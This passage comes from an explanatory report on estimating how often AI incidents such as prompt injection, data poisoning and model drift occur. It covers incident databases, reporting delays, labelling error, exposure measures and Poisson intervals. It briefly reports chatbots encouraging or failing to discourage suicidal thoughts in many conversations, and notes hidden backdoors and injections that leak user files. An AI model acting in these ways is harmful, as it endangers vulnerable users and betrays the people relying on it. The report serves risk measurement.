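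Companies keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws. Outsiders rarely see these records, but a risk manager could start with them to estimate a rate for their own organisation. A complaint that the assistant "sent my file to someone else" may be the only trace of a prompt injection that nobody investigated.

McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents. Governments have decades of experience coordinating reports of software weaknesses, and people generally agree that sharing these reports helps both companies and the public. Collecting evidence of harmful products is much harder politically, because it can increase powerful companies' liability. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority to publish data on hazardous products is still disputed.

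H.R. 9333, the bill before the US Congress, takes a similar approach. The House Science Committee's summary, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, says NIST would set up a voluntary programme and a national database for AI vulnerabilities and failures. An amended text from the House Science Committee (2026) names security incidents and safety incidents separately. A voluntary programme would not change the legal risk, so companies might report attacks on their systems but not their own mistakes.

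That would distort comparisons between the three threats, because a company can report an attack as its victim, while reporting drift looks more like admitting fault. If governments follow McGregor's advice, the reporting probability will rise for prompt injection and data poisoning and stay low for drift. Attacks would then seem to be growing faster than drift even if the true rates had not changed.

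McGregor bases this argument on incentives and on conversations with companies and governments, and does not measure how many incidents go unrecorded. An analyst can use it to decide whether to adjust a count up or down, but not by how much. Lawsuits also reveal some incidents, since court filings are public. Liability may hide many small failures while exposing those serious enough to sue over.

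### Checking press reports against mandatory ones

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which researchers can compare a count based on press coverage with one based on reports that companies must file by law. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year, and penalizes those that don't. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Sophia Abraham and colleagues used these reports to test how well the AI Incident Database tracks the real number of collisions.

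The database listed 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. On average, an incident was reported 170 days after it happened, and 57% of the months had no incidents. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database listed at most 4 incidents in any month, while California's records showed up to 22 collisions a month reported by companies.

The two series barely moved together. Their correlation was 0.123, on a scale where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Squaring that figure shows that the press-based series accounts for about 1.5% of the month-to-month variation in the mandatory one. In case the press was late, the researchers also shifted the series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with a shift of two months, and even that was not statistically significant.

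Abraham and colleagues also tried a less demanding test. They defined six phases that a type of incident can pass through, from no evidence that it occurs, through rapid expansion, to a stage where it is rare and under control. They then assigned each month to a phase twice, once from the database and once from California's reports. The two assignments matched in 15.3% of the months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, subtracts the matches expected by chance:

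kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The score is low partly because 54% of the months had no incident in the database, which put them in a phase that California's records never entered. Even for months with incidents, the database gave almost no information about the phase in California's records. The paper reports an overlap of 85 months, but the stated dates span only 74, so the exact figures may be slightly off.

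Counts based on press coverage can rise even when incidents fall. In October 2023 a self-driving taxi from the company Cruise struck and dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise suspended its operations. Its reported collisions fell from between 6 and 8 a month to almost none. Yet the average number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which the researchers attributed to a burst of coverage. The rise was small enough to be chance, but an analyst who relied on the database would not have seen the fall.

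The comparison makes the database look somewhat worse than it is, because the two sources don't count the same thing. California requires reports of every collision, including trivial ones. The database covers other places too, and its 75 incidents include directions that a navigation app gave during a wildfire and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. For the same reason, dividing the 75 incidents by the 793 collision reports in the study doesn't give a reporting probability. The study is still strong evidence that changes in a press-based count can't be used to measure changes in the number of events. Prompt injection and drift are probably harder to see than a car crash on a public street, so there is no reason to expect press reports to track them better.

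### What the mileage adds

California's mileage records gave the researchers something to divide by. Companies drove 23.4 million miles in autonomous mode between December 2020 and November 2024, and the database has 39 self-driving incidents from that period:

39 / 23.4 = 1.67 recorded incidents per million miles

The raw count was roughly flat over those four years, while the rate fell by about 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, kept the count up. The evidence for the fall is weak, because a trend at least this strong would appear about 27% of the time even if the true rate were constant.

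The figure of 1.67 also has two flaws. The miles were all driven in California, but some of the incidents happened elsewhere. The rate also counts only incidents that reached the database, and dividing by exposure does not correct for unreported ones. If the database had recorded twice as large a share of the incidents that occurred, the rate would have been 3.33.

Deepfakes, the other case in the paper, have no equivalent of mileage. The researchers instead counted the stars, a kind of public bookmark, that eight deepfake tools had received on GitHub. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months because old tools fall out of use. A star indicates interest in a tool but doesn't show whether anyone used it to deceive people.

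From February to September 2025 the database averaged 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in the whole period, yet the adjusted risk, which uses stars as the denominator, was close to its long-term average because the number of stars had also grown. The researchers leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky relative to their availability or whether the number of stars had just grown faster than the number of incidents.

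### Correcting for late reports

Recent months always look quieter than they were, because some of their incidents have not reached the database yet. Epidemiologists have the same problem with new cases of a disease, and they correct for it with a method called nowcasting:

corrected count = incidents recorded so far / share normally recorded by now

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a database normally receives 40% of incidents within one month of their happening and 80% within three. It has 4 incidents from a month ago and 8 from three months ago. Dividing each count by the share normally received by then gives 4 / 0.4 = 10 and 8 / 0.8 = 10, so the apparent fall from 8 to 4 is due only to late reporting.

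For deepfakes since 2021, Abraham and colleagues found a median delay of one day and a mean of 17 days, and 97.7% of the incidents were in the database within four months. They therefore corrected only the last four months of the series and never multiplied a month's count by more than five. Delays for self-driving cars were much more uneven. Their fitted curve implies a median of about 17 days, but the mean was 170 days, so a few very late reports must account for most of the average. They corrected the last six months of that series.

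The method is limited when counts are small. It multiplies the number of incidents already recorded, so its estimate for a month with none is zero, however many reports are still to come. More than half of the months in the self-driving series have no recorded incidents.

Nowcasting also can't add incidents that nobody will ever report, because analysts estimate the usual delay only from reports that arrived. Delays for recent incidents look shorter than they will turn out to be, since a dataset that ends in 2025 can't include a 2024 attack that comes to light in 2029. The researchers also excluded records with impossible dates or delays of more than five years, which together usually made up 8 to 13% of the total.

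These gaps have little effect on a count of prompt injections that cause immediate and visible damage, but they could ruin a count of poisonings. The correction would not cover a backdoor that stays hidden for six years, and a backdoor that nobody finds has no delay to measure.

### Correcting for media attention

When a subject is in the news, journalists and volunteers look harder for examples of it. Abraham and colleagues tried to remove this effect from the deepfake series with a regression, a method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result:

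log(expected incidents) = constant + trend over time + 0.633 × attention + log(exposure)

Attention is the volume of Google searches for "deepfake", in standard deviations from its average. One standard deviation is about 24 points on Google's scale from 0 to 100. Since e^0.633 is 1.88, a month with attention one standard deviation above average should have 88% more recorded incidents than a month with average attention and the same exposure and trend.

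An analyst would correct such a month by dividing its count by 1.88, so a hypothetical count of 10 would become 5.3. But the estimate of 0.633 has a standard error of 0.408, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.85 to 4.2 for the multiplier. The corrected count could be anywhere from 2.4 to almost 12. Because that range includes the original count of 10, the data don't establish that attention inflates the record.

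The correction may also remove real events, because a serious incident can prompt people to search for deepfakes. The researchers acknowledge that no adjustment can completely separate a true increase in incidents from greater vigilance.

They did not make this correction for self-driving cars because they judged bursts of coverage after a crash too short to bias the series, but the Cruise case is evidence against that judgement.

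### Why the researchers turned to experts

After these tests, Abraham and colleagues concluded that current incident reports can't give an exact likelihood, and that none of the statistical models they tried could even identify the right phase from the database alone. They propose that a panel of experts in the technology study the incidents, the exposure data and the corrected series, and then declare which phase a risk is in. Public health agencies made similar declarations during the COVID-19 pandemic, when case counts were incomplete.

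The researchers demonstrate the idea on self-driving cars. They excluded incidents with Teslas, which a human driver supervises, and read the remaining reports for signs that companies had started or stopped operating. They found three turning points: Waymo's first reported incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its withdrawal after October 2023. They say two of the most important changes in the official series match this history.

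The reasoning is plausible, but it is a weak test. The people who read the reports already knew the industry's history and had California's figures, and they did not ask an independent panel to repeat the exercise without that information. The result is also a phase, "rapid expansion", rather than a number. An insurer could take it as a reason to review prices every quarter, but couldn't use it to set them.

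### When the record has the wrong label

A record that passes all five steps can still be put in the wrong category. Even experts disagree about categories that require judgement. In MIT's pilot study, two experienced reviewers classified the same 10 incidents. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for level of risk under the EU's AI Act.

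At first, four of the eight language models in the study did worse than chance at assigning EU risk levels. Clearer instructions brought one model, Claude Opus 4.6, up to the level of the human reviewers. However, the team tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents it had used to write them.

The non-profit OWASP (Open Worldwide Application Security Project) publishes a list of the top ten security risks for applications built on language models, and security practitioners vote on the order. In a much larger study, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, two leaders of the project, Lambros and Wilson (2026), compared that vote with 7,714 public records, of which 6,639 had a usable label. The analysis is their own and not an official OWASP document, but OWASP's 2026 list combines the two sources, weighting the vote at three quarters and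 the data at one quarter.

Most of these records describe weaknesses, not attacks or other events with a victim. The vulnerability lists CVE, GitHub and OSV supplied 6,297 of the 6,639 records (95%), though some of the GitHub and OSV entries may be malicious packages rather than weaknesses. AIAAIC supplied the other 342. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) nevertheless refers to "thousands of real-world AI security incidents" in its announcement of the 2026 list. An insurer who took this literally and divided the total by the years covered would get a rate of published weaknesses and might mistake it for a rate of losses.

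Three language models, Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3, separately assigned every record to one of 20 risk categories or marked it as out of scope. Lambros and Wilson had more confidence in a category assigned by all three models than in one assigned by only two.

They then measured precision, the share of records with a given label that belonged under it, and recall, the share of records belonging under a label that received it. Precision was 93% for prompt injection but only 13% for weaknesses in vector stores, which are databases where an AI application looks up relevant text. Some of the records wrongly labeled as vector store weaknesses were cases of data poisoning, so the error also removed them from the poisoning count.

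### Correcting a count by hand

Suppose the models have labelled 200 records as prompt injection, and that their recall for this category is 60%. Both numbers are made up, while the precision of 93% is the measured one. The number of correct labels is 200 × 0.93 = 186. These 186 are only 60% of the prompt injections in the collection, so the total is 186 / 0.60 = 310. In general:

corrected count = labelled count × precision / recall

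With the same 200 records and the same recall, the count for vector stores would be 200 × 0.13 / 0.60, or about 43. Two categories with the same number of raw records would then have corrected counts that differ by a factor of seven.

Correcting for low precision lowers a count, and correcting for low recall raises it. One statement in the paper is therefore confusing: that categories with low precision receive large upward corrections. This can happen only if recall is low enough to outweigh the effect of precision.

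Lambros and Wilson's statistical model applies the same logic but treats precision and recall as uncertain. It draws 16,000 combinations of plausible values and calculates the ranking for each, so every category gets a range of possible ranks. The ranges are wide where the researchers checked few records. In one category they had checked only one, and the 90% interval for precision ran from 3% to 78%. If 200 records had that label, the interval would correspond to between 6 and 156 correct labels.

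For the 342 records from AIAAIC, the corrections depend mainly on assumptions. Nobody checked the precision of their labels, so the model starts from an average precision of 50%. For 16 of the 20 categories, it also starts from a recall of about 1%. In those categories, the formula above would count a single record as 0.5 / 0.01 = 50 cases.

The answer key has problems too. One person, who is also an author of the ranking, reviewed all 1,200 of the key's records. They first labelled each record without seeing the models' votes, and disagreed with the models on 75% of them. After seeing the votes, they overruled the models on 553 records, or 46%. So the reviewer seems to have moved towards the models' answer in several hundred cases. Some of those changes no doubt corrected honest mistakes, but they make the key less independent of the models it is supposed to test. Lambros and Wilson call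 the single reviewer their work's central limitation and publish all the labels so that others can check them.

About 38% of the reviewed records belonged in no category. The paper gives two accounts of how the models handled such records. According to one passage, the models' consensus placed 2,394 records out of scope, but according to another, the classifier behind the ranking never used that option and put every record into some category. If the second account is right, the raw counts for the largest categories are too high, and correcting for recall can't fix this.

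Four models then relabelled the reviewed records to test whether a better classifier would change the order of the risks. None beat the original classifier, whose order was close to the one in the answer key, with a rank correlation of 0.918. This is some reassurance about the order, although the answer key came from the same reviewer's labels. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so the test doesn't show how well current ones would do. A yearly rate also requires the size of each count, and two lists can rank the risks in the same order with very different counts.

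Recall here is the share of relevant records in the collection that the models labelled correctly. It differs from the reporting probability because it leaves out attacks that never reached CVE or AIAAIC. Those attacks are not in the collection, so even a perfect classifier would miss them.

### Experts and records disagree about prompt injection

The experts' ranking agreed only weakly with the ranking from the records (kappa = 0.20). The 90% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may be no better than chance. Both rankings are uncertain, since only about 29 people voted and only 17 of the 20 categories could be ranked from the records.

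Prompt injection shows one of the largest gaps between the two rankings: experts put it first, but it came twelfth in the records, with an interval from fourth to eighteenth. Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies defend well against this attack, so few successful cases become public. The same point appears in OWASP's published list, and Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, quotes the list's conclusion that "the public count understates the risk".

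That explanation doesn't separate attempted attacks from losses. If a filter stops an attack, there is no loss to report, so a low count of losses is correct. The count is too low only if it is used to measure attempts or to forecast losses for a company without such a filter. The explanation also fits the data poorly, because most of the records describe weaknesses, not successful attacks.

The labels may be part of the reason, because each record receives only one category. A prompt injection that exposes a customer's data is also a disclosure of sensitive information, which ranked near the top in both lists. The models also had trouble separating prompt injection from the exposure of an application's hidden instructions, because many cases involve both. An analyst who needs a count of prompt injections should therefore label each record's method of attack and its harm separately.

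Lambros and Wilson could not rank data poisoning from the records. Nearly all of its cases came from one of the two parts of the collection, either the vulnerability lists or AIAAIC, so they could not cross-check the cases or estimate recall. In the combined ranking they placed poisoning by the experts' vote alone, which put it in a group of three risks just below the top two. Its position therefore reflects how much practitioners worry about it, not how often it happens. Model drift is not among the ten risks on the list.

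### Applying the corrections together

An analyst would normally correct for wrong labels first, then late reports, then unreported events. Suppose a database search finds 20 losses from the past year labelled as prompt injection. At 93% precision and 60% recall, the corrected number is 20 × 0.93 / 0.60 = 31. If 80% of the year's reports have arrived so far, the eventual total will be about 39. Dividing by the reporting probability of 0.012 from the earlier example gives roughly 3,200 losses. All of these inputs except the precision are made up.

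The corrections for labels and delay together only double the count, while the correction for unreported events multiplies it by 83. If the reporting probability were three times as high, the result would fall to about 1,100, and if it were a third as high, the result would rise to about 9,700. Better labels are worth having, but they improve the estimate only slightly as long as the reporting probability is a guess, and none of the studies above measured it for prompt injection, data poisoning or drift. The overlap between independent lists can be used to estimate how many cases are missing from both, but the public AI databases are far from independent because they draw on much of the same press coverage.

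## What to divide by: measuring how much AI is in use

Dividing a count by exposure can turn a rising trend into a falling one. Isaak Mengesha and colleagues give an example from US roads in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. Reported incidents with automated vehicles rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the vehicles drove about 3.3 times as far, so incidents per mile fell by about 42%. When a harm is rare, it also takes a lot of exposure to detect a difference in its rate. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, demonstrating a difference in safety for severe crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles.

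### A question that includes its denominator

Mengesha and colleagues start by writing down what they want to know in a fixed form, which they adapted from the way doctors frame clinical questions:

Among [subjects] that [opportunity], how many [events] per [time]?

The subjects are the people, systems or conversations at risk, and the opportunity is whatever exposes them to the harm. Together they define the denominator. The event is the harm to count. If the question is worded too narrowly, few records will match it. For example, a question about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help would exclude adults and attempted suicides. The researchers treat many such near matches as a sign that the question needs revising.

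The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure separately for two periods, and grades each estimate by the evidence behind it.

| Grade | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | Crash reports that companies must file |
| 2 | Combining partial sources | Number of users multiplied by the share who do something risky |
| 3 | Expert judgement | Specialists agree on a plausible range |
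| 4 | Abstention | No estimate |

The result takes the weaker of the two grades, so excellent data on exposure can't make up for poor data on harm. The analyst abstains if experts can't agree, or if the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest. This limit is generous, since it allows a range of 10 to 900 losses a year, which no insurer could use to set a price.

If both estimates are good enough, the analyst compares their trends. Mengesha and colleagues call a risk "escalating" if harm per unit of exposure is rising and exposure is not falling, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per unit is not. They call it "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per unit is not, and "receding" if harm per unit is falling and exposure is not rising. They call anything else "unclassifiable".

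Trends are more reliable than levels if a database misses the same share of cases each year, because the constant bias cancels out. For example, a database that misses 99% of cases in each of two years still gives the right ratio between them.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The paper's main example is conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The goal was to find out in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025.

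Incident databases were of little help. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after removing duplicates and general news stories the researchers had one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. They therefore built a grade 2 estimate in three steps:

1. They estimated the number of Americans who use any chatbot in a given week from ChatGPT's published user numbers, its share of web traffic to chatbots and the share of its users who live in the United States (about 18%). The result rises from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
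2. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers assumed that this share held for every chatbot and every week of both years. That gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. From OpenAI's tests of its own models, they estimated that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December. They applied these shares to all chatbots too, which gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

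The rate is the number of harmful conversations divided by the number of relevant ones:

2024: 2.4 million / 4 million = 0.60

2025: 4 million / 12 million = 0.33

Harm rose by two thirds while exposure tripled, so the researchers classified the risk as mitigating, with medium confidence.

Doubling the assumed share of users with such conversations from 0.15% to 0.3% would not change the rate, because the harmful and the relevant conversations would both double. The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 depends almost entirely on the third step, in which OpenAI graded its own models on difficult conversations. Competitors may not have improved as quickly. If they had about a third of the users in 2025 and did not improve at all, the rate for that year would be about 0.42, and the fall would be smaller.

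The total number of harmful conversations was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but the monthly number must have fallen sharply in the autumn. The assumed share of undesirable responses dropped from 60% in July 2025 to 8% in October, far faster than the number of users grew. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

The researchers gave each estimate a factor by which it might be wrong. They used 2 for harm, which means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate, and 1.5 for exposure. They then drew many random combinations of values by computer and classified each one. The resulting probabilities were 58.6% for mitigating, 9.8% for escalating and 31.6% for unclassifiable.

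These percentages are imprecise because the two factors are rough guesses. Most of the 31.6% comes from an adjustment that moves probability to "unclassifiable" when the draws disagree about the direction of a trend. Without it, the same inputs give about 82% for mitigating, 14% for escalating and 4% for unclassifiable. The draws also treat errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated one from the other. If they overestimated the number of users, both harm and exposure would be too high and the rate would hardly change.

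### Why cyberattacks could not be classified

The method failed when Mengesha and colleagues applied it to deliberate attacks. They asked how many of the financial firms that criminals attack with the help of AI suffer a data breach each year, counting only firms with at least 1,000 employees. They compared the twelve months to October 2024 with the following twelve months, but could not estimate a trend in either the harm or the exposure.

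To measure harm, the researchers used annual reports by the telecoms company Verizon, which collects cases from investigators, insurers and police. Breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall at large firms may be noise, because Verizon did not know the size of the firm in most of the sector's breaches and the organisations contributing cases change from year to year. No source recorded how much attackers used AI, so the researchers assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks now involve it.

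The exposure was even harder to measure, because it should include every attack, including those that failed or went unnoticed. As the researchers put it, "attackers declare nothing, and failed attacks go unreported". In Verizon's records, 87% of incidents at large financial firms in the first year and 96% in the second were confirmed breaches. Attacks are very unlikely to succeed that often. It is more likely that firms deal with failed attacks themselves and never report them.

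The number of possible targets is easier to estimate, at roughly 1,500 to 2,500 firms worldwide. But it barely changes from year to year, so dividing by it would only reproduce the trend in the incident count.

Prompt injection and data poisoning present the same difficulty. An organisation can partly get around it by counting the opportunities it gives attackers instead of the attacks. For example, it can count the e-mails from outsiders that its e-mail assistant reads, even though it can't know how many outsiders would like to manipulate the assistant.

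### A question for each of the three threats

In the form that Mengesha and colleagues propose, the questions could be:

- **Prompt injection:** Among AI assistants that read text from outsiders, how many loss events does prompt injection cause per year?
- **Data poisoning:** Among training runs that use data or components from outside the organisation, how many produce a poisoned model per year?
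- **Model drift:** Among deployed models whose predictions someone checks against real outcomes, how many cross a set error threshold per year?

Each question has more than one possible denominator.

| Denominator | Most useful for | Main weakness | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations that use AI | Insurance sold to a whole company | A shop with one chatbot counts the same as a bank with 500 agents | Adoption surveys |
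| Systems in use | Comparing departments or products | Companies draw the line around "one system" differently | A company's own inventory |
| Agent sessions | Prompt injection against agents | A session can last seconds or days | Usage logs |
| Untrusted documents read | Prompt injection through e-mail, files or web pages | Attackers target some inboxes far more than others | Usage logs |
| Training runs | Data poisoning | One run can produce a model for one company or for thousands | Developers' records |
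| Model-months (one model in use for one month) | Model drift | A month in a stable market counts the same as a month in a crisis | A company's own inventory |

For prompt injection, the best denominator is usually the number of untrusted documents the system reads, because each one is a separate chance for an attack. An assistant that reads only files written by the company's own staff has little exposure to indirect injection, however many sessions it runs.

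Poisoning rates are most naturally measured per training run, but an insurer also needs to know how many customers use each model. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, more than 80% of deployments depend on just three model providers. One poisoned training run at such a provider could cause losses at thousands of companies in the same year, even though the average rate per company might be low.

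For drift, an analyst should count only the months in which somebody checked the model. If the invented lender has ten models and compares the predictions of only four with what borrowers did, it has 48 model-months of useful exposure in a year, not 120. Including the other 72 would assume that the six unchecked models did not drift.

### How many organisations use AI

Most public data on exposure come from surveys that ask whether a company uses AI at all. The longest-running US series is a survey that the Census Bureau sends to businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists its recent results. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census survey with separate surveys of workers and executives. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and payment records from Ramp, a company spending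 platform. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries.

Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, publishes an annual figure for AI use, which appears in The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) has newer data for Finland.

| What the figure measures | Period | Share | Source |
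|---|---|---|---|
| US employers that used AI in the past two weeks | November 2025 | 17.3% | Kent Applied |
| The same | September to October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| US workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| US workers employed at firms that use AI | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Ramp's US business customers that paid for AI | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
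| McKinsey's respondents in 97 countries whose organisation regularly uses AI | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Benaich |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Published in early 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| EU enterprises with 10 or more employees | 2025 | 20% | The Sofia Globe |
| Finnish enterprises | Spring 2026 | 55% | Statistics Finland |

Using the wrong row can make a rate wrong by a factor of four. Suppose a country has 1,000,000 firms and they suffer 90 losses from prompt injection in a year, both made-up numbers. If 18% of the firms use AI, the rate is 90 / 180,000, or 5 losses per 10,000 firms that use AI. The 78% is a share of workers, and it is higher partly because large firms employ most people and are more likely to use AI. Using it as the share of firms would give 90 / 780,000, or about 1.2 losses per 10,000.

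Allen thinks such differences in who the surveys cover explain much of the gap between 18% and 78%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census data, suggests they explain less. It weights firms by number of employees, which raises the Census figure from 18% to only 32%. The remaining 46 points must have other causes, such as the wording of the questions or the fact that senior executives answer only one of the surveys.

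The payment data are also easy to misread. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026, apparently referring to the same Ramp index. Benaich explains that the index covers only businesses in Ramp's own records, and it can miss free tools and anything a company buys elsewhere. The Census survey is the best of these sources for counting US firms that use AI, as Allen also concludes.

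Even the Census series has a break in it. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, when the Bureau was asking about AI used to produce goods or services. In November 2025 it began asking about AI used in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. If the number of incidents stayed the same, an analyst who joined the two series would see the rate per AI-using firm drop by about 44% because the question changed.

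The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) describes how an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". This seems to have made little difference to the results, since the next two were 24.2% and 25.0%.

When adoption is growing, the exposure for a year is the average level of use over that year. AI use averaged 20.2% across the 24 Census surveys from November 2025 to early October 2026. Using the final figure of 24.6% instead would overstate the exposure by 22% and make the incident rate look lower than it was.

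AI use also varies with firm size. In the data Willison charted, 40.7% of US firms with 250 or more employees used AI by October 2026, compared with between 21% and 24% of firms with fewer than 50. In Finland, 83% of enterprises with at least 100 employees used it. An insurer whose customers are mostly large companies would therefore underestimate their AI use if it applied the national average to them.

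The Eurostat series is useful for comparisons over time. It shows AI adoption rising from 8.1% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) gives a much higher figure for small and mid-sized companies, but that figure comes from a different survey, so it doesn't show that adoption doubled in a year.

### How heavily they use it

A firm counts as a user in these surveys whether it has one chatbot or hundreds of agents. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives use AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, though 69% of their firms have adopted it. According to Allen, 41% of US workers use generative AI at work, but only 12% had done so every day of the previous week. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of the US firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions.

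Trout and colleagues estimated AI use with an index that combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and companies' spending on access to models through programming interfaces (APIs). The index was 19 times as high in 2025 as in 2023. Company spending grew 25-fold, and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold between 2024 and 2025.

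They also built an incident index from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. It rose only 3.8-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. When they left out one source at a time, the fall ranged from 69% to 89%.

Neither index measures exactly what a risk manager needs. The companies' disclosures include banned accounts and removed content, which may be prevented harms. The usage index mostly reflects consumers, and the amount of text processed has grown partly because newer models reason at length before they answer. Trout and colleagues call the incident index "a very noisy signal", and they have only three yearly data points. Trout also works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in AI looking insurable.

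The usage index is close to useless for drift. The invented lender's credit model is not a language model, so we can't use a 25-fold rise in spending on language models to estimate how many credit models are in use.

### How the denominator can reverse a trend

Suppose the invented firm's e-mail assistant reads 100,000 messages in its first year and causes one loss, then reads 400,000 in its second year and causes two. It is correct to say both that the loss rate per system-year has doubled and that the loss rate per message has halved.

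The same thing can happen with real data. The share of EU enterprises that use AI rose about 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2025, while Trout and colleagues' usage index rose 19-fold. The table divides the growth in three incident measures by each of these increases. A result above 1 means the rate rose between 2023 and 2025, and a result below 1 means it fell.

| Measure of incidents | Growth, 2023 to 2025 | Per firm that uses AI | Per unit of use |
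|---|---|---|---|
| Combined incident index | 3.8-fold | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Lawsuits about generative AI | 3.0-fold | 1.2 | 0.16 |
| Generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database | 2.2-fold | 0.9 | 0.11 |

By the combined index, incidents per firm rose by about 50%, while incidents per use fell by about 80%. The two results are compatible because the average firm used AI about 19.26 / 2.47 = 7.8 times as much in 2025, on these figures. The rise per firm is much less certain than the fall per use, because it disappears when incidents are counted from the AI Incident Database alone and because the calculation compares worldwide incidents with firms in the EU only.

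The self-harm trend reverses in the same way. Harmful conversations fell from 0.60 to 0.33 per relevant conversation, but their total number rose by about two thirds. The US population hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, so the rate per resident rose by about the same amount. A developer checking whether its safeguards are improving needs the rate per conversation, while a health department planning crisis services needs the rate per resident.

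An insurer that charges each company a fixed premium is in a similar position to the health department. If incidents per use fell by 80% and it cut its premiums to match, it could lose money, because each customer now uses AI many times more often. It could instead charge by the amount of use, as some motor insurers charge by the mile, but it would then need access to its customers' usage logs.

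## From a handful of cases to a range

The base rate of 0.02 loss events per system-year for the invented e-mail assistants came from 5 losses in 250 system-years. If the firms ran the assistants for another 250 system-years at the same risk, they might have 2 losses or 9. An analyst should therefore report a range of rates that could plausibly have produced the count, not just a single estimate.

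### The Poisson model

The usual starting point is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen at random and at a steady rate. If μ is the expected number of events (the rate multiplied by the exposure), the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1). A firm that expects 2 losses a year has a 14% chance of none, a 27% chance of one, 27% of two, 18% of three and 14% of four or more. So about one year in seven would pass without a loss, even though the risk never changed.

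The formula assumes that every system-year carries the same risk, that the risk stays constant during the period, and that one event doesn't change the chance of another. AI attacks fit none of these assumptions well, because attackers prefer some targets to others, their methods improve, and a trick that works on one assistant often works on others of the same kind.

### Intervals for small counts

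To turn a count into a range, the analyst rules out values of μ that would make the observed count very unlikely. If 2 events were observed, the chance of seeing 2 or fewer would be only 2.5% with a μ of 7.2, and the chance of seeing 2 or more would be only 2.5% with a μ of 0.24. The values between 0.24 and 7.2 form the exact 95% interval. Intervals made this way contain the true value at least 95% of the time if the Poisson assumptions hold.

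| Events | 95% interval for the expected number | Upper limit divided by lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 30 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 1.5 |

Dividing the limits by the exposure gives an interval for the rate. For the 5 losses in 250 system-years, the interval is 0.0065 to 0.047 losses per system-year.

Counts this small are normal for AI attacks. Wang and colleagues found only 2 prompt injections among the 72 cases in their catalogue of agent incidents that caused harm in the wild. If the next edition covered a similar period and had 5, that would be weak evidence of a rise. Even if the risk stayed the same, 5 or more of the seven cases would fall in the second period 23% of the time by chance.

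With no events at all, the lower limit is zero and only the upper limit matters. Analysts usually put the whole 5% on that side and look for the μ that would give a 5% chance of no events:

e^(−μ) = 0.05, so μ = 3.0

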